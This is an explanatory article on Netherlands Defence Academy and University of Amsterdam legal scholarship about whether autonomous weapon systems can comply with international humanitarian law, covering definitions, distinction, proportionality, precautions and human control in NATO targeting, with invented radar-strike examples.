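# Netherlands Defence Academy legal research on autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law

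## The academy's military lawyers and the rules they apply

The Netherlands Defence Academy (NLDA) educates officers of the Dutch armed forces and conducts military research. Military law is one of the subjects of its Faculty of Military Sciences. Since the mid-2010s, lawyers there, often together with colleagues at the University of Amsterdam, have asked whether armed forces may lawfully use autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. They assess these weapons under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties fight armed conflicts and whom they must protect. Its main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

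### Who wrote what, and where

A research forum and two professorships connect the academy to the University of Amsterdam. According to an older university staff profile, the forum, on the Law of Armed Conflict and Military Operations, brought together researchers from the academy, the Amsterdam law faculty and the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. A group of the same name is now a programme within the university's Amsterdam Center for International Law. An academy foundation designated the special chair in the law of cyber operations that Paul Ducheine took up in 2014. The university announced this in *Paul Ducheine professor by special appointment of Military Law of Cyber Security* (2014). The Ministry of Defence later supported the chair in military law that the university gave to Marten Zwanenburg. An author who lists an Amsterdam address on an article may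 therefore also work for the armed forces.

Jeroen van den Boogaard is the best known of these authors. Before becoming assistant professor of military law at the academy, he was a military lawyer in the Royal Netherlands Army, head of the IHL department of the Netherlands Red Cross and a senior legal adviser at the Ministry of Defence. He was assistant professor when he defended his Amsterdam doctorate on proportionality in IHL on 2 October 2019, according to the Amsterdam Center for International Law's notice *PhD Defense Jeroen van den Boogaard* (2019). By the time Cambridge University Press published the resulting book, *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* (2023), he was legal counsel at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and still lectured in Amsterdam.

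Van den Boogaard wrote about autonomous weapons both before and after that move. As an academy lecturer, he wrote a post for Opinio Juris, a blog on international law, about an expert meeting that the Red Cross held in 2016. *Warning! Obstacles Ahead!*, a later post on the same blog from his time at the ministry, deals with the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In another post from his ministry years, which opened a symposium on military AI, he noted that he was writing in a personal capacity, so it is neither academy research nor an official Dutch position.

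Mark Roorda's main contribution is *NATO's targeting process* (2015), a chapter in a NATO volume. Roorda followed the steps by which NATO staff choose and attack targets, and argued that human decisions during this process can keep the use of an autonomous weapon lawful. The University of Amsterdam lists the chapter under its Center for International Law and mentions no academy post, but Roorda thanks Ducheine and Terry Gill for their comments. The chapter is therefore best described as Amsterdam work with academy ties.

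Gill was professor of military law at both institutions in April 2019, when Boddens Hosang and Gill (2019) contributed to the *Soldier Self-Defense Symposium*. He also links the academy to two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on public international law. Gill sat on the joint committee that prepared their 2015 report on autonomous weapons, which cited Roorda's chapter for its account of the targeting process. He was not on the committee for the 2021 follow-up report, and the academy produced neither report.

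Ducheine, a brigadier general and military lawyer who started out as an engineer officer, worked at the academy from 2008 to 2025, the last ten years as professor of cyber warfare. He moved to the NATO Defence College in Rome in mid-2025, according to the University of Amsterdam. He specialises more in cyber operations and targeting than in autonomous weapons. He edited a 2021 volume in Gill's honour with van den Boogaard and others. The book is about control in military operations and includes a chapter on human control over autonomous weapons.

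Zwanenburg has been professor of military law at the academy since 2019 and also holds the Amsterdam chair. He too came from government, having advised the Ministry of Defence from 2002 to 2013 and then the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, where he stayed for a time after the academy appointed him. In 2005 he co-wrote a workshop paper on target discrimination by humans and "agents". His recent work is about military AI more broadly. In 2025 he and three co-authors wrote an Asser Institute policy brief on controlling it through rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when and how they may use force. That November he spoke at West Point about the legal problems that arise when states share data to train and test military AI, and in 2026 he, Ducheine, Gill and Peter Pijpers published *A Research Agenda for Military Law*. The University of Amsterdam lists all of these. Jonathan Kwik, who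 co-wrote the policy brief, had written an Amsterdam doctoral thesis, *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies*, which includes flowcharts for commanders.

In an interview published by the University of Amsterdam about his inaugural lecture, Zwanenburg said states have two main ways to deal with new military technology. They can interpret existing law to fit it or make new rules. He said he works mainly on interpretation, and that getting states to agree is hard either way.

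### Two definitions and one naval gun

Writers define autonomous weapons differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines them broadly as any weapon systems that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when sensor readings such as heat, movement or a radar signal match a general target profile, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. The weapon need not contain any AI, and the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves and software that only advises a human.

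*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), by the Dutch advisory bodies AIV and CAVV, gives a narrower definition. It also requires that the weapon select and engage targets without human intervention, but adds that the targets must match criteria people defined beforehand. A human must also have decided to deploy the weapon, understanding that nobody can stop the attack once it is under way.

Whether the Goalkeeper counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. It is a rapid-fire gun, mounted on frigates, that detects and shoots down incoming missiles faster than a crew could. The ICRC lists close-in weapon systems, the class that includes the Goalkeeper, among the weapons that already function autonomously or have an autonomous mode. The AIV and CAVV excluded it because an operator supervises the gun and can shut it down.

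Under the ICRC's definition, the Goalkeeper is an autonomous weapon. The conditions under which navies use it (against missiles, with hardly any risk to bystanders and an operator at the console) are therefore evidence of how an autonomous weapon can stay within the law. Under the Dutch definition, the Goalkeeper is not an autonomous weapon, because the operator can intervene. The legal question then concerns weapons that nobody can call back, and whether their use is lawful depends almost entirely on the decision to launch them.

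The Dutch reason for leaving the Goalkeeper out is weaker than it looks. The AIV and CAVV themselves conceded that a mistaken engagement may be over before the operator can prevent it. Switching the system off afterwards protects only whatever the gun would have fired at next. If "an attack" means a single engagement of a few seconds, a human may not be able to stop it.

The AIV and CAVV's treatment of the Harpy is harder to follow. This Israeli unmanned aircraft flies a search pattern over an area and attacks radar installations that meet its programmed criteria. In 2015 it was their leading example of an autonomous weapon. In their 2021 report, published in English as *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), they kept the 2015 definition but listed the Harpy as semi-autonomous. The label matters because in the same report they call for a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons and for regulation of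 semi-autonomous ones. The report also sets out five levels of autonomy. At the fifth, which they consider incompatible with IHL, a weapon selects targets and starts attacks based on goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, with no further human involvement. This is close to how they described the Harpy in 2015.

Someone who defines autonomous weapons broadly can still support banning only some of them. The ICRC wants states to prohibit those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict or explain, and those that target people. For the rest, it proposes human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use. A gun like the Goalkeeper could presumably stay in service under these rules.

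Van den Boogaard's 2016 post and Roorda's chapter both start from the broad definition, so their arguments cover the Goalkeeper as well as the Harpy. But Roorda disliked the word "autonomous" because he thought it led people to imagine a machine that governs itself and to expect legal judgement from it. He preferred to write of weapons "programmed to perform targeting tasks without direct human input".

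### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The legal argument turns mostly on three sets of rules in Additional Protocol I. Roorda cites customary rules with the same content for some of them, which matters because customary law also binds states that never joined the treaty. (A further duty, in Article 36, concerns the legal examination of new weapons and applies well before any attack.)

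The first rule is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those that the attacker does not or cannot aim at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An enemy rocket launcher meets that test. A school does not, but it can become a military objective through its use if a rocket crew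 starts firing from the roof, and it can lose that status when the crew leaves.

An attack on a lawful target can still break the proportionality rule. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the incidental harm that the attacker can expect it to cause, whether by killing or injuring civilians or by damaging civilian objects, would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Suppose an army lorry is parked against an occupied block of flats, and the only bomb available would probably bring the building down. The attack would be unlawful because destroying one lorry is too small a gain to justify the expected harm to civilians. Bombing the lorry in an empty field would not raise this problem. The test is based on the harm and advantage the attacker could expect beforehand, so the death toll afterwards does not settle whether the attack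 was lawful. The treaty gives no figure for "excessive", which is much of the reason the rule could be the subject of van den Boogaard's doctorate.

Article 57 sets out the precautions required in an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. For example, staff officers who want to destroy a bridge on an army's supply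 route might schedule the strike for the middle of the night, when there is little traffic. If a full bus then drives onto the bridge, the pilot has to reconsider, because the expected harm is greater than the planners assumed.

These duties require only what is feasible. Roorda quotes NATO doctrine that the law does not judge targeting decisions by a standard of perfection or with hindsight, but does not excuse recklessness, negligence or wilful blindness.

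### Whom the rules bind

None of these articles imposes duties on a weapon. Article 48 applies to the parties to the conflict, and Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets and choose suitable means. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the first version of its position paper, explains that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law depends on what human beings decide and do on their behalf. The ICRC therefore objects to saying that weapons "decide". A person always makes the decision to launch, and the people who plan, order or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. The AIV and CAVV had made the same point in 2015, stating that the weapon makes no decisions and only acts on human-made rules and signals from its sensors.

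Roorda concluded from this that no rule of IHL requires the weapon itself to distinguish between soldiers and civilians or to weigh civilian harm. He argued that the result of an attack must be lawful, whether the attacker ensures this through the weapon's sensors or by choosing when and where to use it.

The 2021 Dutch report is harder to reconcile with that view. The AIV and CAVV reasoned that fully autonomous weapons cannot independently apply the core rules of IHL and that armed forces therefore cannot lawfully deploy them. Read literally, the premise is true of every weapon, including rifles. Elsewhere in the report, they said that without human control there is no assessment against the rules either. This version fits the text of the Protocol better, because the problem is then that no person has done what Article 57 requires. It leaves open whether an assessment before launch can be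 enough, and Roorda and the ICRC differ in emphasis on this. Roorda asked whether the person who launches the weapon can be satisfied that its expected effects will be lawful, and thought that careful planning would make this possible in many situations. The ICRC asks the commander to assess every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, and considers this feasible only under strict limits.

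## Whether a weapon can tell targets apart and weigh civilian harm

In his 2016 post for Opinio Juris, written while he taught at the academy, van den Boogaard was fairly optimistic about distinction. He conceded that it was unclear whether an autonomous weapon could verify that its target was a military objective, but he expected complex algorithms to become able to reliably identify the military advantage of attacking a given target. Computers, data storage and communications had developed exponentially, and he saw no reason why weapons that adapt themselves through AI would not do the same. It seemed to him that IHL was no obstacle to using them in places without any civilians, such as below the surface of the high seas, but he thought the situation was different elsewhere.

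Forecasting military advantage takes more than recognising an object, because the advantage depends on the circumstances at the time. Sonar can show that an object is a submarine, but the advantage of sinking it depends on plans and intelligence at headquarters. Faster processing on board does not supply that information.

For most present uses, the gap hardly matters. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, which IHL treats as military objectives by nature. Most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Complying with the law is also easy on the high seas, for much the same reasons. The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening these limits.

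### Recognising an object and judging its status

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article that defends autonomous weapons against their critics, emphasises the easy cases. In a war between regular armies, much of the fighting aims to destroy equipment, so telling lawful targets from unlawful ones is often a matter of recognising objects such as tanks or fighter jets. A missile that homes in on radar emissions, or an anti-tank weapon that finds armour by radar, can do this predictably. The anti-tank weapon may also strike a civilian construction vehicle that resembles a tank. The article argues that such a mistake does not make the weapon itself unlawful, though a particular use may be unlawful if the commander could expect such vehicles in the area.

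Recognising an object is not enough when its legal status depends on how people are using it. A school has the same shape whether or not a rocket crew is firing from its roof. The ICRC argues that identifying objects that are military by use or purpose depends on contextual cues, which a generalised target profile captures poorly. Fighters without uniforms, who are common in civil wars, pose the same problem.

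Surrendering soldiers are even harder to tell apart from lawful targets, because they wear the same uniform as before but the law now forbids attacking them. Critics say that a machine cannot read intentions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that no attacker has to, because Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Soldiers do this with recognised signs, such as laying down their arms and raising their hands or a white flag. Machines can detect these signs, and some existing platforms already do.

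A weapon therefore doesn't need to know what a soldier is thinking to recognise surrender, but a particular weapon may still be unable to recognise it. Software can recognise raised hands only if the weapon carries a suitable camera and points it at the soldier in time. A munition that homes on heat may pick up much the same signal whether the hands are up or not. The soldier also has to realise that something overhead is about to attack.

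Wounded soldiers may be unable to make any sign, but the law protects them if an attacker ought to recognise that they can no longer defend themselves. The article relies on the principle that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear who is incapacitated. A helicopter crew often cannot, yet the law does not forbid helicopters for that reason. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because commanders also have a duty to choose their weapons with care. The poor view of the weapon they sent does not fully excuse commanders who could have sent one with a better view. A person's status can also change quickly before a strike, and the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would avoid this problem altogether.

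### Strategic, operational and tactical assessments

Even perfect recognition would establish only whether the target is lawful. Van den Boogaard's *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (August 2015) addresses the next question, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. The University of Amsterdam lists the journal article under its Center for International Law. By spring 2016, Van den Boogaard was signing as assistant professor at the academy.

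He expected the first truly autonomous weapons, using AI, to be available soon. Because some writers cite proportionality as an important obstacle to their lawful use, he asked whether the proportionality rule would preclude it. He examined the aspects of the rule that count against such weapons and those under which civilians might be better protected if armed forces used them. He concluded that autonomous weapons cannot make proportionality assessments at the operational or strategic level on their own, and that humans will not disappear from the battlefield in the near future.

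Van den Boogaard (2019), in *Proportionality in international humanitarian law*, the Amsterdam thesis he finished while at the academy, described features of the proportionality rule that count both for and against a machine's ability to apply it, although he did not sort them this way. "Excessive" has no fixed meaning, and military advantage depends so heavily on context that he thought a baseline was harder to set for it than for civilian harm. Both points count against a machine. He also accepted that the commander of a unit that is surrounded and pinned down may consider the unit's survival when planning what to do next. This point favors a machine, because an unmanned weapon has no life to save and its user can accept more risk to it for the sake of civilians.

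Van den Boogaard's conclusion refers to three levels of military command. In his simplified account, a tactical commander decides incident by incident, an operational commander plans and decides attack by attack, and strategic decisions concern the campaign as a whole. He held that commanders must assess proportionality at all three levels.

Van den Boogaard's examples show how much the higher levels require. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British Ministry of Defence used earlier air operations to estimate that an air campaign would kill around 150 civilians and injure 500. He welcomed the use of past experience but called such an estimate worthless unless someone compares it with the military gain. After NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal reviewed the whole campaign, which involved 10,484 strike sorties and about 500 civilian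 deaths. It saw no sign in these figures that the campaign aimed to cause substantial civilian casualties. He pointed out that the committee did not explain what standard it had used. A programmer would have trouble writing down such a standard if a legal committee with months to work could not state one.

Ruling out two levels does not show that a machine can make the assessment at the third, the single tactical attack. The words "on their own" also allow for a human to make the assessment and the weapon to carry out the attack. In his thesis, van den Boogaard returned to the last page of the article and asked whether anyone should trust an autonomous weapon, "only a very sophisticated 'pocket-calculator'", to decide whether civilian harm is excessive. That doubt applies at every level. The phrase is now a poor description of AI, but the doubt can also be about who should be responsible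 for the decision, which better software would not resolve.

A single strike cannot always be assessed separately from the wider campaign. In Van den Boogaard's example of an air strike on one tank in a village that nobody yet plans to capture, only the harm and advantage of that strike count. Destroying an air-defence system, however, may allow many later operations to begin. He argued that a commander may count that wider advantage but must then count civilian harm on the same scale. Some single strikes therefore require the kind of assessment that he thought a machine could not make.

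Lawyers also disagree about how much autonomous activity makes up one attack. *Balancing military and humanitarian interests*, an Asser Institute notice about an article by Jonathan Kwik, gives the example of a weapon that a commander activates at noon and that fires seven shots at four tanks. Activated again at three o'clock, it fires six shots at four others. This could count as two attacks (one per activation), eight (one per tank) or thirteen (one per shot). Kwik proposes a scaling method to help commanders decide the scope of an attack. That decision affects how they treat errors. Van den Boogaard thought that commanders can normally ignore malfunctions when assessing a single attack, but not a larger operation, because armed forces know their weapons' failure rates. If every shot is a separate attack, a known error rate may never be part of anyone's assessment.

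### How a commander weighs harm against advantage

The thesis divides the weighing into four steps. The commander assesses the expected civilian harm and the anticipated military advantage, assigns a value to each, compares the two values, and decides whether to launch, postpone or cancel the attack. To assign the values, van den Boogaard proposed a scale of five ranks: marginal, minor, medium, major and massive. Earlier writers had used three, which he found too coarse for real combat. He thought states could develop fairly objective guidelines for ranking harm, for instance by linking the ranks to the casualty estimates that already determine how senior the officer approving a strike must be. Military advantage is harder to standardise. He wanted any such guidelines to help commanders decide, not to authorise attacks, and he admitted that the method may be useless when there is no time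 to plan.

On a grid with harm ranked along one side and advantage along the other, the permitted attacks lie on one side of a rough diagonal, where advantage exceeds harm. Within a zone along the diagonal, reasonable commanders may disagree without any of them breaking the rule. The line is not straight. Van den Boogaard thought an attack with marginal advantage and marginal harm should not go ahead, even though the two ranks match, because so small a gain is unlikely to be "concrete and direct".

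He also argued that commanders should favour civilians in close cases and hold back when harm and advantage are equal. This is hard to reconcile with the zone of permitted disagreement, because if a commander who attacks in a balanced case breaks no rule, the law does not seem to require restraint. Perhaps the zone describes when others may condemn a decision, and the commander should still favour civilians when making it. A programmer would need to choose between these two standards. In *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, a book based on the same research, van den Boogaard (2023) still called the rule an inherently subjective and imprecise yardstick that nonetheless protects civilians.

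Van den Boogaard's third factor is the probability of success, meaning the likelihood that the advantage and the harm will both turn out as expected. An attack on a senior enemy commander that would bring a major advantage and cause medium harm would normally be lawful, but he considered the same harm excessive if the chance of hitting the commander is very small. He had in mind the American strikes of 2003 on Saddam Hussein and other Iraqi leaders. According to a former Pentagon targeting chief, fifty strikes killed a couple of hundred civilians and none of the intended targets. Van den Boogaard thought that a better-than-even chance was not enough and that commanders should be "pretty sure" or "very confident". A Chatham House report from a project in which he took part treated likelihood as something to consider when giving weight to harm and advantage, not as a separate factor.

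The ranks only put cases in order, so the result of any arithmetic on them depends on which numbers are chosen. Suppose a programmer numbers them from 1 to 5 and halves a major advantage, from 4 to 2, because the attack has an even chance of success. If medium harm, 3, is certain, the program cancels the attack. Numbering the ranks 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 keeps them in the same order, but half of 10 is 5, so the attack goes ahead. Nothing in the law favours one set of numbers over the other. Even without multiplication, someone must decide how the two scales compare before a program can rank "major" advantage above "medium" harm, and much of the legal judgement lies in that decision.

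Van den Boogaard did think software could help commanders decide. He suggested surveying military personnel and civilians about where they would draw the line in various scenarios, then having an AI system run many small variations on the results, which might narrow the grey area. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, an article on AI systems that advise commanders, is more cautious about such methods. It traces the habit of quantifying targeting decisions back to the Vietnam War and argues for a fuller understanding of civilian harm. A survey would also measure what people find acceptable, which could be more or less than the law allows.

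### A radar beside houses

Van den Boogaard wrote the method for commanders, but an invented case can illustrate what an autonomous weapon would have to do to follow it. Suppose a brigade wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar at the edge of a village, fifty metres from a row of houses. The brigade has a loitering weapon that, like the Harpy, searches an area for radars that match its target profile.

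At the moment of launch, the commander goes through the four steps. The radar threatens helicopters that are due to evacuate a surrounded unit the next morning, so attacking it offers a major advantage. The warhead is small, and the staff expect broken windows and perhaps a few light injuries, which they rank as minor harm. The advantage clearly outweighs the harm, so the commander is inclined to launch.

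The probability of success complicates this, because the weapon will search several square kilometres for two hours and the radar is on a lorry, which may be beside the village clinic when the radar next transmits. A second radar in the area may also match the profile but have no bearing on the evacuation. The staff were confident about the outcome of a strike at the edge of the village, but they have authorised a strike on any match in the search area. They could restrict the weapon to the open ground by the road, or to the twenty minutes in which a drone has the radar in view. If every strike that remains possible would bring a major advantage and at most minor harm, a person has done all the weighing before launch and the weapon only has to match signals.

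If the staff keep the wide search area, someone or something has to rank each possible strike when it arises. A good sensor might count the people near the clinic. To rank the advantage, the weapon would also need to receive word that the brigade had called off the evacuation, and to work out what the radar was still worth. This is a tactical strike on one vehicle, but the value of the target comes from an operation that the weapon cannot observe. (What the commander must do if things change after launch is a question about precautions.)

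### Who has to do the weighing

Lawyers had debated this on the German blog Völkerrechtsblog a few months before van den Boogaard's article came out, starting with Sebastian Wuschka's *Proportionality assessments under IHL* (2015). The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have done, which leaves some discretion, and Wuschka argued that no program can exercise it. Programmers cannot foresee everything on a battlefield. Fixed values for targets and casualties would defeat the purpose of judging each case, because a target's worth depends on the state of the whole conflict. He thought choosing at random among the permitted options would be incompatible with the right to life under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Human commanders use their conscience, and he found support for this in the Martens Clause, which refers to the laws of humanity and the public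 conscience. He concluded that autonomous systems cannot legally be entrusted with the assessment.

The argument about foresight assumes a weapon that works from a list of situations, which a system that learns from examples does not need. The argument about conscience would hold regardless of technical progress, but it relies on a contested reading of the Martens Clause.

Rebecca Crootof agreed that machines could not weigh civilian harm, but argued in Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015) that this did not make using autonomous weapons unlawful. She regarded them as weapons, not commanders. The human who authorises the attack makes the assessment, and the law requires only that the use be lawful given what that person knows at the time. In her example, a commander launching the Harpy does not know which radar it will hit, but knows that it will attack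 only radars that fit its parameters, within a certain area and time. If every action open to the weapon would be proportionate, the commander may launch it. She advised against long unsupervised missions and unfamiliar terrain. Roorda's chapter takes the same approach, as does the restricted search in the radar example.

In *Identifying even more Common Ground* (2015), Felix Boor and Karsten Nowrot objected to the Harpy example, pointing out that civilians use radar too and that a mobile military radar may be operating near a hospital or a school. A commander who knows only that the weapon will hit radars does not know enough to judge the civilian harm. This does not refute Crootof, but it means that satisfying her condition takes detailed intelligence. Boor and Nowrot doubted that there was much room for lawful use in practice.

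Rieke Arendt disputed the premise that the commander always decides. In *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015), a reply with the same title as Crootof's piece, Arendt called a weapon automated if a given input always produces the same output, and autonomous only if the same input can lead to several outputs, which gives the machine some discretion. The Harpy is automated by this test, and Crootof's answer works for it. But the commander does not choose the target of a truly autonomous weapon, so Arendt held that the system makes the final assessment.

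Arendt then separated estimating civilian harm and military advantage from weighing one against the other. Computers can make the estimates, and commanders already use programs that simulate the effects of an attack, but nobody has found a way to quantify the weighing. The weapon may therefore attack only where civilian harm is unlikely, and Arendt would let it run the simulation to check this. This conclusion is close to van den Boogaard's remark about the high seas, but it extends to any place where the forecast is good enough.

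Arendt's claim that a legal duty falls on the machine is hard to accept, because Article 57 addresses people. But the practical point doesn't depend on that claim. If a weapon has real discretion over its targets, the person who launches it may be unable to list the possible strikes, in which case they cannot satisfy Crootof's condition. Much of the dispute between Arendt and Crootof is about which weapons should be called "autonomous". They agree that no machine in 2015 could weigh civilian harm, and both allow some use of weapons that select their own targets.

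Craig Martin argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* (2025) that autonomous weapons would probably have difficulty applying the proportionality rule reliably and predictably in certain settings, and that states should adjust IHL in response. In his earlier thesis, Van den Boogaard drafted a stricter proportionality rule but did not necessarily support changing the existing one, because negotiations might produce something less protective.

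Sari (2026) challenges Crootof more directly in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Verifying a target includes gathering information, checking that information's reliability, judging the target's legal character and establishing which particular person or object it is. An operator who launches a weapon against a category of targets cannot yet identify the particular target, so Sari concludes that nobody can complete verification at launch. The proportionality assessment applies only to attacks on military objectives, so it has to come after verification. The operator therefore cannot complete that assessment at launch either.

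The argument is strongest when the possible targets differ in status or surroundings, as they do when the loitering weapon searches the whole village. If the commander has confined the weapon to open ground where any transmitting radar would be military, knowing which one it will hit would barely change the assessment.

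## Precautions and human control before and after launch

Sari's objection is much weaker once a commander has narrowed down what the weapon can hit, so the decisions people make before launch matter a great deal. In *'Autonomous' Weapons and Human Control*, Van den Boogaard and Roorda (2021) argue that the debate was too narrow and misguided from the start, because talk of "autonomy" leads people to look for control in the weapon and to propose restrictions on particular technologies. In their view, the law requires control over the effects of force, and people can exercise it through decisions they make before, during and even after the use of a weapon.

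HBO Kennisbank, a Dutch research repository, lists the chapter as output of the academy's Faculty of Military Sciences, under the scrambled title *‘Autonomous’ Control Weapons and Human* (2020). This makes it more clearly academy research than Roorda's 2015 chapter. The University of Amsterdam also lists it, under its Center for International Law.

Article 57 does not use the word "control", so any requirement of human control has to be derived from the duties it imposes. The nearest textual basis is probably Article 51(4)(c), under which an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The article does not specify when the effects must be limited, so a commander who restricts a weapon's operation before launch may comply as well as one who steers it to its target.

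### From political goals to a launch order

In 2015 Roorda went through the earlier decisions one by one, using NATO's 2008 doctrine on joint targeting. The first are made well above the staff who pick targets, by the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body. The Council gives the campaign commander strategic goals and approves "target sets", broad classes such as ground forces, electric power or transport. If a set includes civilian installations, forces may attack them only where they qualify as military objectives. The commander must ask the Council before attacking a target outside these sets.

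The targeting process has six phases, which often overlap. In the first, staff officers translate the commander's goals into effects and tasks. Distinction already matters here, because the officers may plan to destroy or neutralise only military objectives. They may direct other measures, such as information campaigns, at civilians.

In the second phase, the staff develop and validate individual targets. They check each target against the law and the rules of engagement, and check whether the intelligence is accurate and credible, which makes up much of the duty to verify targets. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. For the radar at the edge of the village, they would ask whether destroying another part of the air defences, farther from the houses, would protect the evacuation helicopters just as well.

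The choice of weapon comes in the third phase, when the staff also consider non-violent means. Jamming the radar for an hour might be enough. They reject any weapon they expect to cause excessive harm, after weighing that harm against the advantage, and they may reject one if another would spare civilians better. An autonomous weapon is simply one of the options. (The weapons review under Article 36 should already have removed weapons that nobody could use lawfully.)

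In the fourth phase, the commander assigns a weapon and a unit to the target and passes on the restrictions identified so far. These can be lenient if the commander trusts the unit to comply with the law, and strict if not. Roorda was writing about units, but the same reasoning applies to a weapon that cannot tell a clinic's car park from an army vehicle park.

In the fifth phase, the unit repeats these steps in more detail, studying civilians' daily movements, the best hour and direction for the attack, how the munition will fragment and what else might explode. It gives a warning if circumstances permit. Then someone launches the weapon. The sixth phase, assessment of the results, comes too late to protect anyone the first strike hit, but a second strike requires a fresh judgement. This is probably the main way people can exercise control "after" a weapon's use.

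The process works best for what NATO calls deliberate targeting, where the staff already know the target, such as a particular vehicle at a particular place. In dynamic targeting, they have approved only a class of targets, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and must collect more data on each one before attacking it. They cannot do this after launching a weapon that searches for a class of targets.

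Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) centred their criticism on the idea that commanders exercise control at the planning stage, which they called the "Dutch approach". They wrote their paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. They found the approach largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity, and deeply problematic if the weapon is active among civilians. Even for targets that planners have mapped in advance, they wanted a person to approve the attack after the program selects the target. They made an exception for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, where they thought a human supervisor with a veto might be enough.

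Roorda anticipated part of the difficulty. His safeguards include avoiding operations that lead to dynamic targeting and choosing target types that do not resemble nearby civilian objects, but he did not make a second human approval a condition of lawful use.

### The last human decision

Roorda's analysis depends on the moment after which people can no longer influence the direct violent effects. That moment comes when a sniper pulls the trigger, but for a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes at takeoff, even if the platform fires its first munition an hour later.

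Whoever makes this decision must be convinced that the expected effects will be lawful, and must otherwise postpone or cancel. Roorda named five things they need to know: the present situation, how the weapon will behave, what could change before it takes effect, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the mission require. He also noted the paradox that the more sophisticated a weapon is, the less its commander may understand how it will respond, and the more tightly the commander may restrict it.

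Jonathan Kwik's *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* examines how a field commander who orders an attack can make a reasoned choice from information about the weapon's technical parameters, the environment and the enemy's countermeasures. The thesis, awarded in February 2024, is not academy work. Roorda described how a headquarters arrives at the same decision, but did not include countermeasures among the five factors, although an enemy who knows which signal a weapon targets could place a decoy transmitter beside a hospital.

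Kwik also treated the duty to cancel or suspend an attack as one of the rules that may prohibit a commander from using an autonomous weapon in the first place, and looked for extra precautions that only this technology requires. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, outlines a hypothetical targeting system built from the start to comply with IHL. In Roorda's view, the law does not require such a system, though commanders might well want one.

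### Buses beside the radar

Suppose the brigade adopts both restrictions, so its loitering weapon may search only the open ground by the road, and only during the twenty minutes when a drone has the radar in view. The road is empty when the commander launches the weapon. Eight minutes later, three buses carrying families out of the village pull over next to the radar lorry. The staff can see them on the drone's video, but nobody can recall the weapon because it has no data link.

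The staff took every precaution available in the planning phases. But Article 57 requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive, and everyone in the room can now see that it would be.

A weapon that searches for its target leaves more time for civilians to arrive after launch than an artillery shell does. This difference matters to the possible defence that gunners cannot recall a shell either, and nobody considers artillery unlawful for that reason. If civilian vehicles stop at random somewhere in the original search area about once an hour (an invented rate), the probability that at least one stops there within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*). This is under 1% during a shell's thirty-second flight, 28% during a twenty-minute search and 86% during a two-hour search. If the open ground by the road gets a tenth of these stops,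 the probability of a stop there within twenty minutes is about 3%.

Limits on area and time can therefore greatly reduce the risk. A limit on target type helps much less here, because the weapon is about to hit the right radar and only the surroundings have changed. All three limits make it less likely that anyone will need to cancel the attack, but they do not provide a way to cancel it.

Whether that is enough depends on how one reads the duty. If it applies only while someone can stop the attack, the brigade has broken no rule, but armed forces could then escape the duty by buying weapons without a data link. It seems better to look for any fault in the choice of weapon. If the brigade could have used a weapon it could call back, without losing much of the military advantage, it should have. If it had no such weapon and the evacuation could not wait, the launch may have been lawful despite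 the buses, provided the staff had good reason to think the road would stay empty. Roorda suggested setting up a perimeter to prevent such changes, but a brigade can hardly close a road that the enemy holds.

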